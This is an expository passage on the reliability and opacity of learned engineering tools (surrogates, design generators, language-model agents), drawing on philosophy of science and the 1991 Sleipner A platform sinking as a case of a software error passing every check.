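# Using opaque learned tools in safety-relevant engineering

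## How learned engineering tools work and what makes them opaque

A learned tool is an engineering tool whose behaviour comes from fitting to data or from automated search. Most engineering software instead follows rules that people wrote out. A finite element program, for instance, divides a part into small cells, applies known equations for force and displacement to each cell and solves them together. An engineer who doubts the answer can check the equations and the code. Most learned tools do not allow this kind of check. A tool is opaque when its user cannot follow the steps from input to output.

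Engineers now use three kinds of learned tools in work on aircraft, vehicles and buildings, where an error can injure people. A surrogate model quickly predicts the result of a slow simulation or physical test. A design generator takes required properties and proposes a shape, layout or circuit meant to have them. A language model, trained on text and code, writes calculations, programs and reports on request, and can operate other software.

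### Surrogate models

To find the forces on a wing, an engineer normally runs a computational fluid dynamics program, which solves the equations of air flow numerically on a mesh of points around the wing. Industrial programs usually solve the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations, which use an approximate model in place of the fine detail of turbulence. A large case can take thousands of iterations over millions of unknowns, according to *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations* (2026), and the engineer must repeat the computation for every new shape, speed or angle. In car design, an accurate flow simulation takes hours per run, according to *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (2026), and a design team may want to compare many body variants and ride heights.

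A surrogate replaces the simulator S with a fitted function Ŝ such that Ŝ(x) ≈ S(x) for the inputs x of interest. Engineers first run the simulator on many chosen cases and store the results. They then train a neural network, which is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program changes the weights little by little until the network's predictions are close to the stored results. The engineers keep some cases out of training to measure the network's error on them afterwards. The user sees only the finished network, which takes a new shape and returns a prediction, often within seconds.

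Training cases can take a lot of computing time to produce. *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (2026) simulated two-dimensional flow past airfoils (wing cross-sections) and used about 13,580 processor core-hours on the cases with the finest mesh. Its surrogate predicts pressure and velocity in the surrounding air, and pressure and friction on the surface. Mixing coarse and fine simulations in the training data cut the computation needed to generate it by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.5, at the same average error of 2%. That is a sensible saving, but it means that part of what the network learned came from simulations known to be cruder, and a predicted pressure map doesn't show which part.

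*Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction* (Salesses, Sainvitu and Benamara, 2026) describes a network that makes predictions for a whole aircraft. It won a contest on NASA's Common Research Model, a standard airliner shape for research. The network takes a point on the surface, the direction the surface faces there and the flight conditions, and returns the pressure and friction at that point. Repeating this over the surface gives a coloured map much like the one a simulation gives. A conventional solver also reports residuals, which measure how far its current answer is from satisfying the equations, but a surrogate's prediction comes with none unless somebody computes them.

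*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a surrogate also inherits the limits of the simulation behind it and adds its own approximation error. According to *Learned Warm Starts*, predictions that are good enough for early design may not be reliable enough for certification or for the loads database, the collection of forces that engineers use to size the structure. The paper proposes using the surrogate's answer as a starting guess, which a conventional solver then corrects.

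### Design generators

A design generator takes the performance an engineer wants and proposes a shape. *Dflow-SUR* (2025) describes one that generates aerodynamic shapes using flow matching. In training, a network receives existing shapes mixed with random noise and learns which way to move a noisy shape to make it plausible. To produce a new design, the program starts from pure noise and follows those directions in small steps. A surrogate model can estimate the performance of the candidates along the way and push them towards the required performance, so the engineer doesn't have to run a full simulation of each one.

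The network has thus learned roughly what shapes of this family look like, and the surrogate supplies the information about what makes them perform well. The user sees a finished shape and some predicted figures, but no explanation of why a given curve is where it is.

Other generators need no example designs. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random candidates, scores each one, keeps the best, and alters and recombines them to make new candidates. It repeats this for many rounds. The engineer defines how candidates are scored, and the search finds whatever designs raise the score.

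### Language models and agents

Developers build a language model by training a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of text and code. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts. An engineer who asks it for a beam calculation gets formulas, numbers and commentary in the form a colleague might use.

An agent is a language model connected to other software, so that it can run a program, read the result and try again. *CAX-Agent* (2026) describes one for structural analysis. The user states the problem in a chat window, and the language model writes a script in the command language of a commercial finite element program. That program runs the script, and the user receives images of the result. A separate, fixed program controls how often the language model may retry and when it must stop. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports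 on 1,369 real simulation runs with a similar system, and describes the aim as setting up and managing solvers rather than replacing them.

The numbers come from a conventional solver with known equations, but the language model chooses the loads, supports, material and mesh in the script. If those choices are wrong, the solver will give an accurate answer to the wrong problem. *CAX-Agent* cites an earlier benchmark, FEABench, in which up to 88% of commands were executable but completing the whole problem remained difficult. Newer models may well do better, but a script can still run without posing the right problem.

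### How widely engineers use them

Surrogate models have been in use the longest of these tools. According to NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, engineers have used them for decades, and combining them with numerical simulation is an industrial standard for design optimisation.

The use of language models and other generative tools has recently grown fast. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share of US architecture and engineering workers who use generative AI for their job at 29.8% in the third quarter of 2024 and 63.1% in the first quarter of 2026. The series is uneven (it fell to 26.7% in early 2025 and rose by 15 points in the latest quarter), so the trend is more reliable than any single value. The question was also broad enough that an engineer who uses a chatbot only for e-mail would answer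 yes.

Surveys of organisations suggest that routine use is more modest. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) drew on 1,883 responses from construction worldwide. About two-thirds reported some use of AI, up from just over half the year before, but the largest group (39%) was still running early pilots. Another 19% used it regularly in specific processes, and about 4% used it widely. The software firm Bluebeam surveyed 1,000 professionals in architecture, engineering and construction and found that only 27% used AI in their operations (ASCE, 2025).

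The highest figures come from SimScale's *Engineering AI Is Redefining Product Design* (2026), which found AI assistants in use at 67% to 76% of organisations, depending on the stage of development, and fully autonomous agents at about 10%. About 8% routinely let AI make pass/fail decisions at design gates, the points where a project needs approval to continue. SimScale sells simulation software with AI features, and its 350 respondents were senior engineering leaders at companies with more than 1,000 employees, so these numbers are probably well above the average for the profession. None of the figures measures how many safety-relevant calculations used a learned tool.

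### Three meanings of "self-learning"

People often describe these tools as self-learning, and the word hides differences that matter a good deal when somebody has to approve one.

Many learned tools do not keep learning in use, because their makers fit the weights and freeze them before release. This holds even for tools trained by trial and error. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recounts how a drone controller trained this way beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it, because its training did not carry over to the new course. Even with frozen weights, two runs of the same language model can give different answers, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

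Other tools search anew for each problem. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) describes an optimizer that adjusts the shape of a small aircraft's wing together with its control, using a surrogate at every step. The paper compares runs with and without a limit on the surrogate's uncertainty. Without the limit, the optimizer moved to shapes whose performance the surrogate happened to overestimate, and the surrogate's confidence fell almost to zero. With the limit, confidence stayed at 0.97, and the median error was 3.5% against XFoil, a conventional airfoil program. The surrogate could have been adequate on ordinary shapes in both cases, but a search favors extreme predictions, including some that are extreme because they are wrong.

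In the remaining, literal meaning, the tool still changes while engineers use it. The system in *PDE-Agents* keeps a knowledge graph, a linked store of facts about materials, meshes and earlier runs. In a controlled experiment with 100 tasks, its quality score on hard tasks improved by 8.8% as the graph accumulated run history. A tool can therefore behave differently in June than in March even though its language model's weights have not changed, and test results from March may no longer apply. Users may notice much the same thing when a supplier replaces one frozen version with another, but that change comes from an update, not from learning in use.

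### Where the opacity comes from

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of science and was developed for ordinary computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it, roughly, those that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque to X when X could never know them all, given the kind of creature X is.

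Opacity by this definition is relative to a person and a moment, so a tool can be opaque to its user and less so to its maker. A conventional flow simulation is also essentially opaque, since no human could check every operation in it. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers the definition too narrow. For engineering purposes, its main weakness seems instead to be that it puts a RANS solver and a neural network in the same class. An engineer knows what each part of the solver is for, even without following each step, whereas a network's weights have no assigned purposes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes a safety researcher's description of network behaviour as "scattered across its weights and links with little meaning to an observer".

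According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes three sources of opacity in learned systems, which were often conflated in earlier debate.

- **Secrecy.** The owner conceals how the system works. A supplier might withhold the training data of a surrogate, for example. Disclosure removes this.
- **Lack of technical knowledge.** The information is available, but only a specialist can read it. Teaching the engineer, or hiring a specialist, removes this.
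- **The scale and workings of the learned model.** This part remains when a specialist has every file. Publishing ten million weights gives the reader ten million numbers.

Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people involved. If he is right, educating engineers better would not reduce this opacity.

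An engineer can sometimes avoid the problem of scale by choosing a smaller model. A quadratic formula in three variables has ten coefficients, and a person can read off what each one does. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) notes that such classical surrogates remain effective when a problem has few variables, but cope poorly as geometry becomes more complex. Readable models therefore tend to become inadequate for the problems whose simulations need the most computation. Writing a system as explicit rules also does not guarantee that anyone can follow it. MIRI's overview raises the question of whether 100,000 rules are easier to understand than a network with 100,000 nodes.

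### Four things an engineer may or may not understand

Disclosure is useful even when it does not make a network easier to interpret. An engineer can use a list of the training cases to see which wing shapes the surrogate was not trained on. This knowledge about the tool differs from knowledge of how it works internally, and arguments about "understanding" a tool often go wrong because people mean different things by the word. A hypothetical bracket from a design generator can illustrate these different meanings.

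| What the engineer understands | What the engineer can then explain | For the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's inner working | Why the tool gave this output and no other | What in the training and the weights led to a rib at this place |
| The tool's record | How often, where and how badly it has erred | In 200 earlier brackets it underestimated stress six times, always in thin walls |
| The output | How the proposed thing works, or how the calculation proceeds | How the load travels through the ribs to the bolts |
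| The problem | What the product must do, and what failure would cause | Which loads, temperatures and vibration it must survive, and who stands beneath it |

An engineer can understand a tool's output without understanding how the tool works, or the reverse. An aerodynamicist who can't interpret the inner workings of a surrogate model can still read its pressure map and notice a shock wave in an impossible place. In evolutionary search, the algorithm may be a page of code that any programmer can follow, even when no one understands the design it finds. MIRI's overview cites Melanie Mitchell's observation that evolved programs are often long, with irrelevant parts attached to the core, and that working out by hand what the core does is sometimes almost impossible.

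When a language model prints a calculation with commentary, the commentary is part of the output, though it looks like an account of how the model reached the answer. A reader can follow the calculation line by line and may find that it is right or wrong, but this does not show how the network produced it. In the construction survey by Storey and colleagues, one respondent worried that newly qualified staff were already using AI and "blindly trusting it". These staff have the least experience of the engineering problem, so they are the least able to notice when a fluent answer does not address it.

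Engineers check results through verification and validation, which draw on different items in the table. In verification, they check whether an output meets its stated specification, for example that a bracket must carry 10 kilonewtons with stress below a set limit. This requires a grasp of the output, or at least a way to test it. In validation, they check whether an output or a model is fit for its real purpose, which requires a grasp of the problem. For the bracket, they would check whether 10 kilonewtons is the right load and whether the bracket holds in the actual machine.

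The terms verification and validation also apply to simulations. *PDE-Agents* reports testing its solver on three problems with exact mathematical solutions. The error shrank with the square of the mesh spacing, so halving the spacing cuts the error to about a quarter. The paper describes this as validation of the numerical core, but in the terms used here it is verification, because it shows that the program solves its equations correctly and doesn't show whether those equations describe a real part. A surrogate, which approximates a simulator, can match it almost perfectly and still give wrong predictions for the real wing if the simulator's turbulence model was wrong for that flow.

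## Why a tool can be used without being understood, and when that is justified

Engineers relied on things they could not explain long before learned tools existed. An engineer who specifies a high-strength bolt rarely knows the metallurgy behind its strength grade, and few reviewers would object. Four conditions make this workable: a simple interface, answers that are easier to check than to produce, a track record, and trust in other people who tested the tool. Learned tools meet some of these conditions much better than others.

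### Four conditions for use without understanding

An interface is simple when a user can work correctly from a short list of inputs, outputs and limits. Someone who runs a finite element program never sees how a compiler turned its source code into machine instructions. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) uses the computing term "information hiding" for concealing details that are essential at a lower level but not at the level where the user works. Hiding details is safe only if the user can do without them. A surrogate with three input boxes for speed, angle and altitude looks simple, but its user also needs to know which shapes the training data covered, and the interface may hide that.

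Some answers take less work to check than to produce. Suppose a structural model consists of 1,000 equations, Ku = f, where K holds the stiffnesses, f the loads and u the unknown displacements. Solving n equations by ordinary elimination takes about n³/3 multiplications, or some 330 million here. Checking a proposed u takes only n² multiplications, or one million, to multiply it by K before comparing the result with f. (Real stiffness matrices consist mostly of zeros, so the gap is usually smaller.) The check works the same way whether u came from a solver, a neural network or a guess. However, it covers only the equations as written, and the answers to many engineering questions are harder to check. For example, finding out whether a weld will survive twenty years of vibration can take more work than predicting whether it will.

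A track record can justify using a method that nobody can explain. Hydraulic engineers size canals and sewers with Manning's formula, v = (1/n) R^(2/3) S^(1/2), where v is the water's speed, n is a roughness value, R is the flow area divided by the wetted perimeter, and S is the slope. The formula came from measurements of flowing water, and engineers used it long before anyone derived it from a theory of turbulence. *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) reports that seismologists have forecast aftershocks with empirical laws for decades. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) gives older examples. Alchemists tested acidity with litmus centuries before chemists had the concept of pH, and Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his day could not account for refraction.

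Most engineers also depend on tests that other people carried out. They take the yield strength of a steel plate from the mill's certificate, which is based on tests in which a laboratory pulled samples apart on a calibrated machine. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig's requirement that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. A supplier's brochure for a surrogate would fail this requirement if it cited satisfied customers who bought the tool because of the brochure, and neither they nor the supplier had tested it.

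### The case that reliability is enough

Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism, the best-known philosophical defence of this kind of reliance. They treat opacity, in Humphreys's sense, as a problem of justification. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the output of any large simulation. They compare this with mathematics, where people prove statements about all whole numbers without trying each one, because they have reasons to trust the method of proof.

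Their solution adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In simplified form:

*If S believes p because of the output of m, and m is a reliable computational process, then S's belief in p is justified.*

Here S is a person, m might be a stress simulation, and p might be "the peak stress is below 200 megapascals". Reliability matters because of what it implies for the next result:

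P(next result is right | the tool is reliable) > P(next result is right | the last one was right by luck).

A user does not have to follow the steps inside a tool, but does need grounds for calling it reliable. Durán and Formanek list four: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. They consider verification and validation stronger than expert judgement, which can be idiosyncratic. They also require reasons for trusting the verification procedure itself, but leave open where this chain of reasons ends.

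Robustness analysis means comparing several different models to see whether they agree. In one example, researchers ran a detailed simulation of an epidemic among individual Italians alongside a model of linked populations. The more the models differ, the more informative their agreement is. Two surrogates that learned from the same simulations, for example, can agree closely and both be wrong.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning. He sorts the evidence for reliability into technical performance, fit with established science and expertise, and scrutiny by wider communities. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the same framework to teams of people and AI, and describes the scrutiny as practices that make reliability open to challenge, audit and correction over time.

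Durán also argues that accuracy alone does not establish reliability. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But criminality is a legal and social category, and Durán sees no body of knowledge that would connect it to facial features. Similarly, if most of the cracked samples came from one scanner, a crack detector could score very well by recognising the scanner.

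Sources differ somewhat on what "reliable" means here. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the account as frequentist, meaning that it is based on how often the tool has been right. Durán prefers propensity, which is how the tool would perform over an appropriate range of cases. The difference matters in engineering because a surrogate may have been right on 500 nearly identical brackets, but that record is little evidence of how it would perform on another type of bracket.

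The account's main gap is that it leaves "appropriate range" undefined. Buijsman and Durán (2024) acknowledge in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that the account does not specify how the different kinds of evidence combine, or for which cases a given model is reliable. Someone has to work that out for each tool, and for most engineering purposes this is the hard part.

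### The argument from medicine

A separate argument for relying on tested but unexplained tools comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, which clinical trials eventually showed to be false. By this argument, doctors should prefer whichever diagnostic system proves more accurate in careful tests, even if nobody can explain its answers. Critics reply that accuracy does not help patients if doctors misinterpret the output, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors can understand may lead to better treatment.

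The argument from medicine applies only partly to engineering. It depends on how little doctors know about causes, and it uses structural engineering as a contrast, since engineers there have good models of the important causes and can explain why an arch carries its load. Someone who accepts an unexplained stress prediction for a plain steel frame gives up an explanation that is readily available. The comparison with aspirin is closer for turbulence, soils or weld fatigue, where engineers already depend on fitted curves. Even there the evidence usually differs, because a drug trial can include thousands of patients, while a bridge is typically built once.

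### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science distinguish discovery, in which people find ideas worth pursuing, from justification, in which they show that a claim holds. Duede argues that a neural network's opacity need not prevent justified knowledge when people can establish the result by other means, but that it becomes a problem when they treat the network's output as a claim in its own right. A design generator avoids this problem if all its proposals go through conventional analysis and physical tests.

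One of his two cases is a network that DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict which cells of ground around a large earthquake would have aftershocks. For each cell, it took twelve numbers derived from calculated changes in stress and returned a probability. The classical stress theory had an AUC of 0.58 on this task, and the network reached 0.85. The researchers took this as a sign that the theory could be improved. They compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that a few of these, including the maximum shear stress, accounted for most of the predictions. A revised theory built on those quantities would have to be justified by its physics and its own forecasts, so nobody would need to interpret the network.

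Mignan and Broccardo then reanalysed the same data. They found that a single artificial neuron with two adjustable parameters also reached 0.85, against 13,451 parameters in the original network. Members of the same research team had already published equivalent results for these stress measures in 2017. Mignan and Broccardo did slightly better still, at 0.86, with two quantities that need no stress calculation:

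P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d,

where r is the distance from the rupture and d the average slip of the fault, both in metres. A reader can see how this formula behaves. P is one half where z is zero, which is about 24 km from the rupture for a slip of 1 m and about 77 km for 10 m. The formula also has obvious limits: at that threshold only 5.4% of the cells it flagged actually had aftershocks, the same share as for the network.

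Duede's logical point still holds, because the physics never depended on the network. But the case is much weaker as evidence that the discovery needed an opaque model, because the useful quantities had already been published.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Where people do treat a network's output as a claim, Duede thinks the familiar reasons for trust do not apply. He considers a track record insufficient, partly because a network can score well on cases that resemble its training data but perform poorly on unusual ones. He then considers whether a network could be trusted in the way instruments or experts are.

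A Geiger counter is reliable because radiation physically sets off an avalanche of electrons in its gas. Early users of thermometers did not understand heat, but the mercury still expanded by the same physical process each time. A surrogate has no such physical connection to the wing, since it calculates its output from the numbers it receives. A conventional simulation is also a calculation, but its developers know which principles it implements and when they apply, while nobody knows this about a trained network.

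Trust in experts depends on reasons that someone can examine. A physicist can accept a theorem from a mathematician because other mathematicians have checked the proof. Duede argues that even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could evaluate them. He still thinks relying on networks can be justified, but in a new way that philosophers have yet to work out.

Both comparisons seem somewhat closer than he allows. An engineer can test a surrogate with two or three inputs densely and establish its limits much as a calibration laboratory would. This gets harder with more inputs, because a network may behave differently between two tested cases, while mercury does not. Experienced doctors and engineers often judge by patterns they cannot fully put into words, but a good expert will usually notice when a case is unlike anything they have seen. A surrogate returns a pressure map for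 almost any shape, and it gives no warning that a shape is unfamiliar unless its developers have added a measure of uncertainty.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that people often accept opacity without needing to. An interpretable model, in her sense, has a form that people can follow or that respects what they know about the subject. It might be a short list of rules, or a function in which predicted stress can never fall as the load rises. One way to build such a model is to penalise size during fitting, by choosing the model f that minimises

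(fraction of training cases f gets wrong) + λ × (size of f).

With λ = 0.01, the fitting program adds a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

Rudin calls it a myth that making a model interpretable must reduce its accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection reports, free-text trouble tickets and cable records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Using models the team could read brought larger gains, because reading them exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin. She also reports that three simple rules predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score for US courts that needs more than 130 inputs. Long input lists also create more chances for error. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance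 of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

She discusses two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that deployers would then rarely if ever use black boxes for such decisions.

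Nobody can search every possible interpretable model, so a literal proof is probably impossible. Rudin's evidence also may not extend to every kind of data. Her strongest results come from tables whose columns have clear meanings, such as age or number of arrests. She accepts that deep networks have large advantages in image recognition and that interpretability is much harder to define there, although she thinks developers can build in some of it without losing accuracy. The geometry of a whole car body is more like an image than a table, and simple surrogates tend to handle it poorly. If the readable model is less accurate, the people who rely on the product suffer the consequences.

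The weaker rule still seems well suited to engineering. Fitting a simple formula to the same data usually takes much less time than producing the data, and the aftershock study shows how much we can learn from doing so. Rudin accepts black boxes as an aid to discovery, for example to find out what accuracy is possible, so she and Duede largely agree on that point.

### Three situations

How much these arguments matter depends on the job. If a company designs another bracket of a familiar type, with its walls, load and material well inside the range of 200 earlier ones, computational reliabilism fits well. The engineer needs to understand the problem and the tool's record, but not its weights. The record has to be specific. Because all six underestimates in the earlier bracket example involved thin walls, "97% correct" understates the tool's accuracy for thick walls and may greatly overstate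 it for thin ones.

Sometimes nearly every case a tool handles is routine. Buijsman and Durán cite the explanation that AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, works so well because the library of known structures for single protein domains is essentially complete. Even so, it can correctly predict the folded shape of a haemoglobin chain without showing the iron-containing haem group, although that shape would never exist in nature without the group attached. A user needs to know the biology to avoid wrongly concluding that the chain folds this way on its own.

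A tool's track record may not apply to a novel design. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that learned to stand in for part of a climate model. It performed well on its test set but failed when sea-surface temperatures were more than 4 kelvin higher. One explanation they discuss is that the network represents no physical process, such as convection, that would still apply in warmer conditions. With a novel design, it is sensible to treat the tool's output as a suggestion and justify it by conventional analysis and tests. The engineer then needs to understand the output well enough to test it, and the problem well enough to know which failures to test for. A computational reliabilist can agree, because the checking is now the process that has to be reliable.

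In the last situation, a product has failed and someone must find out why. The tool's track record shows how often it has erred but not what happened this time. Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, discusses a sample requirement that a vehicle stop from 100 km/h within 10 m on a poor road. Ji asked a language model why the design record gave 10 m, and it correctly answered that the figure was physically impossible. Stopping from speed v in distance s takes a deceleration of v²/2s, here 38.6 m/s² or about 3.9 times gravity, which is more than tyres can deliver on any road surface. But the record contained no derivation, standard or author for the figure, so the model had supplied all of this reasoning from its training. Ji points out that another tool or prompt might produce a different account, with nothing in the record to decide between them.

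An investigator needs to know what people decided and on what basis, and a plausible reconstruction cannot replace that. To find the physical cause, they also need to understand the output, such as how the load travelled through the part. If the error came from the tool, they need the exact version and its inputs. They can then change one input at a time to find the conditions under which the error appears, even if they cannot interpret the weights. Secrecy can prevent this. During the California wildfires of 2018, a proprietary model from the company BreezoMeter rated the air as good while other models showed it to be dangerous, and Rudin writes that the public will never find out why.

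### What explanation methods can add

Explanation methods try to recover some of the missing understanding after training. A common approach fits a simple model around one case. For a surrogate f that predicts stress from inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the explanation near a particular bracket x* might be

f(x) ≈ f(x*) + a₁(x₁ − x₁*) + a₂(x₂ − x₂*) + …

where each coefficient a shows how strongly one input affects the prediction. If x₁ is wall thickness and the load stays the same, an engineer might expect a₁ to be negative, because a thicker wall usually carries the load at a lower stress. A positive a₁ would then be a good reason to distrust the tool or to look for an unusual effect. A negative one is reassuring only up to a point, since the predicted stress could still be wrong by half. The approximation may also fail a few millimetres away.

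Rudin adds that an explanation cannot match the network everywhere, because then it could replace the network. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know when. She also criticises saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog.

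Even a faithful account of a model's internal steps would not show that its output is true. Durán considers it circular to justify an output by pointing to the same functions that produced it. Wu and Zhang could have listed every facial feature their network used and still had no grounds for calling anyone a criminal. Durán concedes that an explanation might reveal that a model ignores what matters scientifically, which would be evidence about its reliability.

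Explanations therefore seem more useful for finding faults than for approving results. Rudin describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment, not the patient's condition. She thinks even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this. Organisations also appear to use explanations to find faults. A survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* found that they often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting.

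## How tool errors reach finished products, and how much checking a tool needs

### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger, Norway. Its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering it in the water to prepare for fitting the deck. The crew heard a loud bang, and water rushed into one of the shafts faster than the pumps could remove it. All 22 people on board escaped, and the structure sank within 18 minutes. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

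The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts. Small triangular gaps called tricells remained where the cells met. The tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater once the cells were submerged, so their walls had to keep the water out of the adjacent cells and shafts. The owner, the Norwegian state oil company Statoil, considered 24 other possible causes before concluding that a tricell wall had failed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). The builder's own investigation reached the same main conclusion. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed this conclusion.

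The wall gave way under a head of about 65 metres of water. It should have safely resisted 70 metres, and with the usual safety factor of 1.5 it should not have failed below 105 metres. Its strength was therefore about 62% of what the design required.

### What was wrong in the calculation

The design team had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements and calculated the forces on each one. The calculated shear force in the tricell walls (the force that pushes one slice of the wall past the next) was 47% below the correct value according to Statoil's figures, 45% according to NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) and 43% according to Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004).

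A hand calculation gives the right shear force in one line. If a horizontal strip of wall has length L between its supports and the water presses on it with pressure p, each end carries half the load:

V = pL/2.

NAFEMS uses a simplified tricell with a wall 5 metres long. Under 65 metres of seawater, the water pressure is about 0.65 megapascals, so each end of the wall carries about 1.6 meganewtons per metre of height, equal to the weight of about 165 tonnes. An analysis with Sleipner's error would have put this force at less than 0.9 meganewtons per metre.

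The error came from how the model represented the wall. A finite element program calculates stresses at a few points inside each element, and an engineer can add these up to find the total force across a section. When NAFEMS did this beside the end of its simplified wall, coarse meshes gave a shear force with the wrong sign. Even on the finest mesh, the answer varied by about 20% of the true value depending on which side of the section the stresses came from. The program also calculates forces at the corners of the elements, and these gave the exact shear force even on the coarsest mesh.

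The design had other faults. The formula for the wall's shear strength came from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, and it overestimated how much compression along the wall would help. By that formula, the wall would fail at 120 metres of water, which met the 105-metre requirement. The stirrups, steel bars that strengthen a wall against shear, also stopped just below the place where the wall failed. Collins and colleagues calculated that continuing them upwards would have added about 20 metres of water. The wall would then have survived the deck fitting, but without the required margin. Statoil's investigators concluded that even correct forces would not have led to a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis.

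### How the error passed the checks

Wackers reconstructed the design work from investigation reports and interviews with the engineers. To save weight, the engineers had made the walls thinner than on earlier platforms, and then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. They filled the sharp corners with concrete, which shortened the walls but also reduced the number of elements along each wall in the model from six to four. Colleagues considered this a smart solution. Nobody objected in the internal reviews, at Statoil, or at Veritec, the outside firm that checked parts of the design. The engineers learned only after the accident that the model had needed six elements along each wall.

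Veritec did warn in its reports that long, narrow elements could make the results inaccurate, and two consultants then reviewed every distorted element. The team corrected some but left the ones in the tricells, whose angles were off by 13 and 26 degrees. According to a handbook for the program, results would generally be good up to 45 degrees. Similar elements had also passed review in the cell domes of a larger platform. The decision was reasonable given this evidence, but the precedent came from a different part of the structure.

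The results then went to another firm, Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, which designed the reinforcement. A printed report showed only some of the details and loads. Much of the rest went as data files straight into the program that calculated where the concrete needed steel. The software also picked out critical locations for engineers to check by hand. It did not pick out the ends of the tricell walls, because one program had underestimated the load there and the other had overestimated the strength. The manual check was unlikely to find these errors because the faulty results had determined where the engineers looked.

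The project had also given up some physical protection. The engineers considered placing a minimum amount of steel at every level, regardless of the calculation, but decided against it. Wackers attributes the decision to cost, weight, the lack of space in the thinner walls and confidence in the software. The previous platforms had closed tricells with pipes and valves that let the crew control the water pressure. Sleipner's tricells instead had open holes half a metre wide.

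Wackers argues that there was no error during the design. No rule prohibited the elements the team used, the design passed every formal review, and investigators could identify the mistake only because they knew the outcome. This explains well why competent people noticed nothing, but it seems too generous as a judgement of the calculation, because the team could have applied V = pL/2 without knowing the outcome. A professor told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong. That may be unfair to people who had to cover several thousand locations and several hundred load cases, but the means of checking were available. For the replacement platform, engineers went back to the hand methods of twenty years earlier, and they had designed all of the structure and built most of it by the time new computer results arrived.

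Engineers understood the finite element method well in 1991, and the team could have explained its equations. The analysis was still opaque to them in Humphreys's sense, because they did not know that their choice of mesh had almost halved the calculated value of a critical force. A learned tool is much harder to inspect, but an open method can leave people in nearly the same position if nobody examines how it produced a particular number. Ivar Holand (1997), of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, listed automatic warnings in commercial software and better teaching of basic structural mechanics among the lessons.

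### Why several checks can miss the same error

A tool's error reaches a product when the tool makes it, every later check misses it, and someone builds the result. In symbols,

P(error in product) = P(tool errs) × P(all checks miss it | tool errs).

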